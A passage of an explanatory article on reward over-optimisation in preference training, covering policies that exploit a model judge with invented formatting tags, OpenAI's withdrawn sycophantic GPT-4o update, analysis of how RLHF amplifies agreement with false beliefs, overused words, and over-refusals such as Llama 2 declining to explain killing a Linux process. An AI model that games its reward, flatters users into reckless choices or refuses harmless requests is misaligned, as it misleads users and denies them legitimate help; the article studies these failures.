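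Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that much depends on the source of the reward. They trained models on the same school-level mathematics problems, using either a rule that checked the answer and its format or a score from 1 to 5 given by a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which saw the correct answer. The table gives the trained models' true accuracy on test problems.

| Reward and policy size | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
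|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the rule supplied the reward, dropping the KL penalty did no harm and helped the smaller policy. When the judge supplied it, the larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without the penalty, but rose from 37.5% to 55.5% with it. The policies trained without the penalty filled their answers with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, which led the judge to accept wrong answers even though it had been given the correct one.

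With the judge, the smaller policy's gain from the penalty was within the variation between runs, and the results for the larger policy don't include repeated runs. The judge was also a small, general language model following instructions, not a reward model trained on comparisons, and a stronger judge would be harder to exploit. The experiments with general instructions did use trained reward models, and unregularised training again did worse than training with a KL penalty, though it did not collapse.

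Rule-based rewards also have weaknesses. In the runs that rewarded both correct answers and correct format, the unregularised 0.5B policy focused too much on format, which was easier to learn. On a harder set of mathematics problems with a rule-based reward, an unregularised 1.5B policy kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250, but its accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. These changes are small, but they suggest that regularisation can still help when a reliable checker provides the reward.

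## Signs of over-optimisation in released models

Researchers detected over-optimisation in the experiments by measuring proxy scores and KL divergence, but users of a released chatbot see only its answers. They are unlikely to see anything like the rude pleas in the 2020 summaries, because a developer would notice those before release. The suspected signs are milder, such as flattery, padding and overused words. OpenAI has described one case in some detail, an update to its GPT-4o model that it withdrew in April 2025.

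### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert describes a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, which the model called "incredibly powerful".

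OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with fresher training data and changes to the model's memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

The combined model did well in offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. The small group of users who tried it also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they were concerned about its tone and style, not flattery. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI released the model because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

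OpenAI knows directly what it changed, what its tests showed and why it released the model, but it is less certain about what caused the flattery. It "believes" that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" added to the shift. It has not published a comparison run without the new user-feedback signal. Lambert says more firmly that user feedback overpowered the main rewards. His explanation is that reinforcement learning improves whichever objective is easiest to move, which he describes as an intuition.

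An invented example shows how a change in weights could have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the older signals but 1.5 points lower on user feedback. If user feedback has 30% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25 points. At 50%, the flattering answer leads by 0.25 points. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.05, the best policy would go from odds of 148 to 1 in favour of the frank answer to the same odds in favour of the flattering one.

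The 2020 experiments kept the reward model fixed and trained harder against it. In this case OpenAI changed the reward, and it does not say whether it also trained harder. The flattery shows that the combined reward was a poor measure of quality, but it is unclear whether less training on the same reward would have produced a good model.

The trial also measured much the same thing as the new reward, namely whether users liked the answers at the time. OpenAI said in its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone who is encouraged to pursue a reckless plan may click thumbs-up today and regret the plan next month. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its release process and let some users try models early. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with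 a model's behaviour, even when the trial results are good.

### When a reward favours agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the earlier evidence that RLHF increases sycophancy as mostly observational. They work out when it must do so, defining sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. If the starting model agrees with a false belief a fraction p of the time, the best policy under the KL penalty changes that fraction by

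p(1 − p) × (A − C) / Z

A is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, C is the same average over its correcting answers, and Z is the average over all its answers. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when A is greater than C. The exponential gives high scores so much weight that a few highly rated agreeing answers can be enough to make A greater than C.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time. The reward model gives every correction a score of 1. It gives 95% of the agreeing answers 0.3, but the other 5%, which are especially warm, get 3.

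| β | Share of answers that agree with the false claim |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 97% |

Corrections score higher on average than answers that agree with the user (1 against 0.435), so light optimisation makes the model more truthful. Heavier optimisation makes it agree almost every time. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model would conclude that training reduced sycophancy.

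Shapira and colleagues also argue that the effect nearly vanishes when the starting model is confident in its own knowledge, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. But the effect can still be large. If the starting model in the example agreed in only 1 of 1,000 answers, the best policy at β = 0.25 would still agree 13% of the time.

One paper reports that reward models often favoured agreement in its experiments, and that this changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration tested. It proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level.

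### Stock phrases, length and hedging

Lambert lists several signs of over-optimisation in early chat models: flattery, stock phrases such as "Certainly!" and "As an AI language model", repetition, hedging, excessive apology and refusals of harmless requests. He also considers length the easiest surface feature to over-optimise. The evidence that reward models cause these habits is much stronger for some than for others.

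Overused words have been easier to study because Meta released versions of its Llama model from before and after preference training. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the two versions continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. The trained version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base version, and 813 of those were also more common in its text than in the real abstracts. But the trained version had also learned to follow instructions, use tools and avoid unsafe answers, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of preferences.

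Juzek and Ward tested directly whether people prefer text with more of the overused words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workers technology companies often hire as labellers. Participants chose between abstracts of similar length and content, one of which contained more of the overused words. The researchers excluded nearly half the participants, mainly for failing attention checks. The rest chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

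Training can turn even this slight preference into a strong tendency. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.096. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of writing the preferred abstract by e^(0.096/0.05), or about 7. Llama's preference training used DPO, which has the same optimal policy. The result is based on only 30 pairs of abstracts, so it may not hold for other texts.

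Juzek and Ward also point out that labellers and users may have different tastes, so labellers who like the word "nuanced" could reinforce its use even if users are tired of it.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) tests reward models on the phrase "rather than". All four models scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than without it. A control clause of the same length that drew no contrast produced most of the same gain, so the models were mainly rewarding extra text. In sentences from a 2019 conference, only two of the four models scored the contrast clearly higher than the control. People who compared whole responses also favoured the phrase, at least as much as language-model judges did.

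The evidence is weaker for a related habit, epanorthosis, in which a writer corrects a statement to make it stronger. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) identifies RLHF as probably the decisive cause, but acknowledges that this is an inference, since it does not compare models before and after preference training. The way software selects each word may also contribute.

The extra credit for added text is consistent with the length bias of the 2020 reward models. Lambert reports that people also tend to prefer longer answers on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised that an experimental version, tuned to please these voters, ranked second on the site. That version wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The version Meta released had a more moderate tone and later ranked far lower. This shows that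 a developer can produce such a style by optimising for votes, but it does not show whether Meta used a reward model.

There is less evidence about hedging, but one reward model learned to overrate apologies, which makes a similar error plausible for cautious language. Excessive refusals can have causes other than over-optimisation, such as developers deliberately rewarding caution. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 Chat refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, says it would be inaccurate to blame such refusals on the training method. They also reflected the developers' guidelines for the training data and the instructions given to the deployed model, and some products had separate safety filters.

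### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's investigation of its models' goblin metaphors could go further because staff had access to the reward scores. After GPT-5.1 came out, they measured a 175% increase in how often ChatGPT wrote "goblin". The "Nerdy" personality later accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so a Nerdy response mentioned goblins, on average, about 78 times as often as other responses. Part of this difference came from the personality's instructions, which asked for playful language, but the reward for that personality also gave higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins.

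OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred, and said later training could reinforce it. Some of the model's outputs become examples for supervised training, so the next model learns the habit before reinforcement learning begins. Staff found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the supervised data for GPT-5.5.

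A KL penalty offers little protection once this happens, because the new starting model already writes about goblins. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before staff found the cause. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

The habit also shows a limit of scoring answers one at a time. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. The joke becomes annoying when it appears in many answers. A reward model that scores each answer separately cannot detect this, so the language model could become repetitive even if every score were correct. Stock phrases may sometimes arise this way too, and the fault is then a loss of variety, not over-optimisation.

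### Summaries that lose their emotion

The over-optimised summaries of 2020 invented quarrels. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) report the opposite fault in newly trained summarisers, whose summaries were too neutral. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on Reddit posts and news articles that were clearly positive or negative, and used automatic classifiers to measure how much the sentiment of the summaries varied. A lower variance means that more of the summaries are close to neutral.

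| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change from supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | – | 0.210 | – |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |

Three annotators also compared 50 pairs of summaries. On average, they rated the PPO summaries 2.1 for emotional expression and the supervised model's summaries 3.4.

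Krasitskii and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is the main cause, although they think the reward model may contribute. This is hard to reconcile with how the penalty works. A larger β should keep the policy closer to the supervised model, whose variance was 0.210, but the variance moved further from that value as β rose. The figures could still be right if light training removes most of the emotion and heavier training restores some of it. But then the reward would have caused the initial loss, and a large enough β would prevent it.

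They support their conclusion by dividing the training signal on emotional words among the parts of the objective. They report that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative signal, but in their table, 82% is the fraction of the penalty's own signal that was negative. The same figure for the reward model is 58%. The table does not give the penalty's share of the total. The earlier *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) put that share at 62%, with 28% for the reward model and 10% for PPO's limit on updates.

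Weakening the penalty only on emotional words raised the variance from 0.121 to as much as 0.167. This is better evidence that the penalty matters, because it comes from changing the penalty itself. But if the reward model gave emotional words lower scores, a weaker penalty should have let the policy drop more of them. The increase suggests that the reward model favoured emotional words, which leaves the original loss of emotion unexplained.

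The earlier paper covers eight languages and compares the summaries with their source texts. Variance fell from 0.72 to 0.54 (25%) in English and from 0.64 to 0.40 (38%) in Hungarian. The table gives no per-language figures for the supervised model, so some of the loss may come from shortening the text. The researchers used machine translation to produce the texts in different languages, and acknowledge that it may have altered their emotional tone.

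A reward model could also favour bland wording directly. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that most of the ten reward models tested gave higher scores to more common words. This preference would favour "bad" over "appalling", but it would not explain the spread of "nuanced".

### Missing measurements

Researchers can't show that a released model is over-optimised without knowing whether a less heavily trained version was better. OpenAI's accounts of the flattery and the goblins give no KL divergence or penalty strength, and they describe several changes that took effect together. Even a clear change in style after preference training may be an improvement. Lambert publishes answers from the open Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models before and after DPO. The later answers keep the same facts but add headings and numbered lists, and he finds them easier to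 read.

Comparing two versions of a model can show what preference training changed, but people would have to rate several versions, as OpenAI's labellers did in 2020, to tell whether the training went too far. They should also rate the answers again after acting on them, since trial users liked the flattering GPT-4o when they first read its answers.
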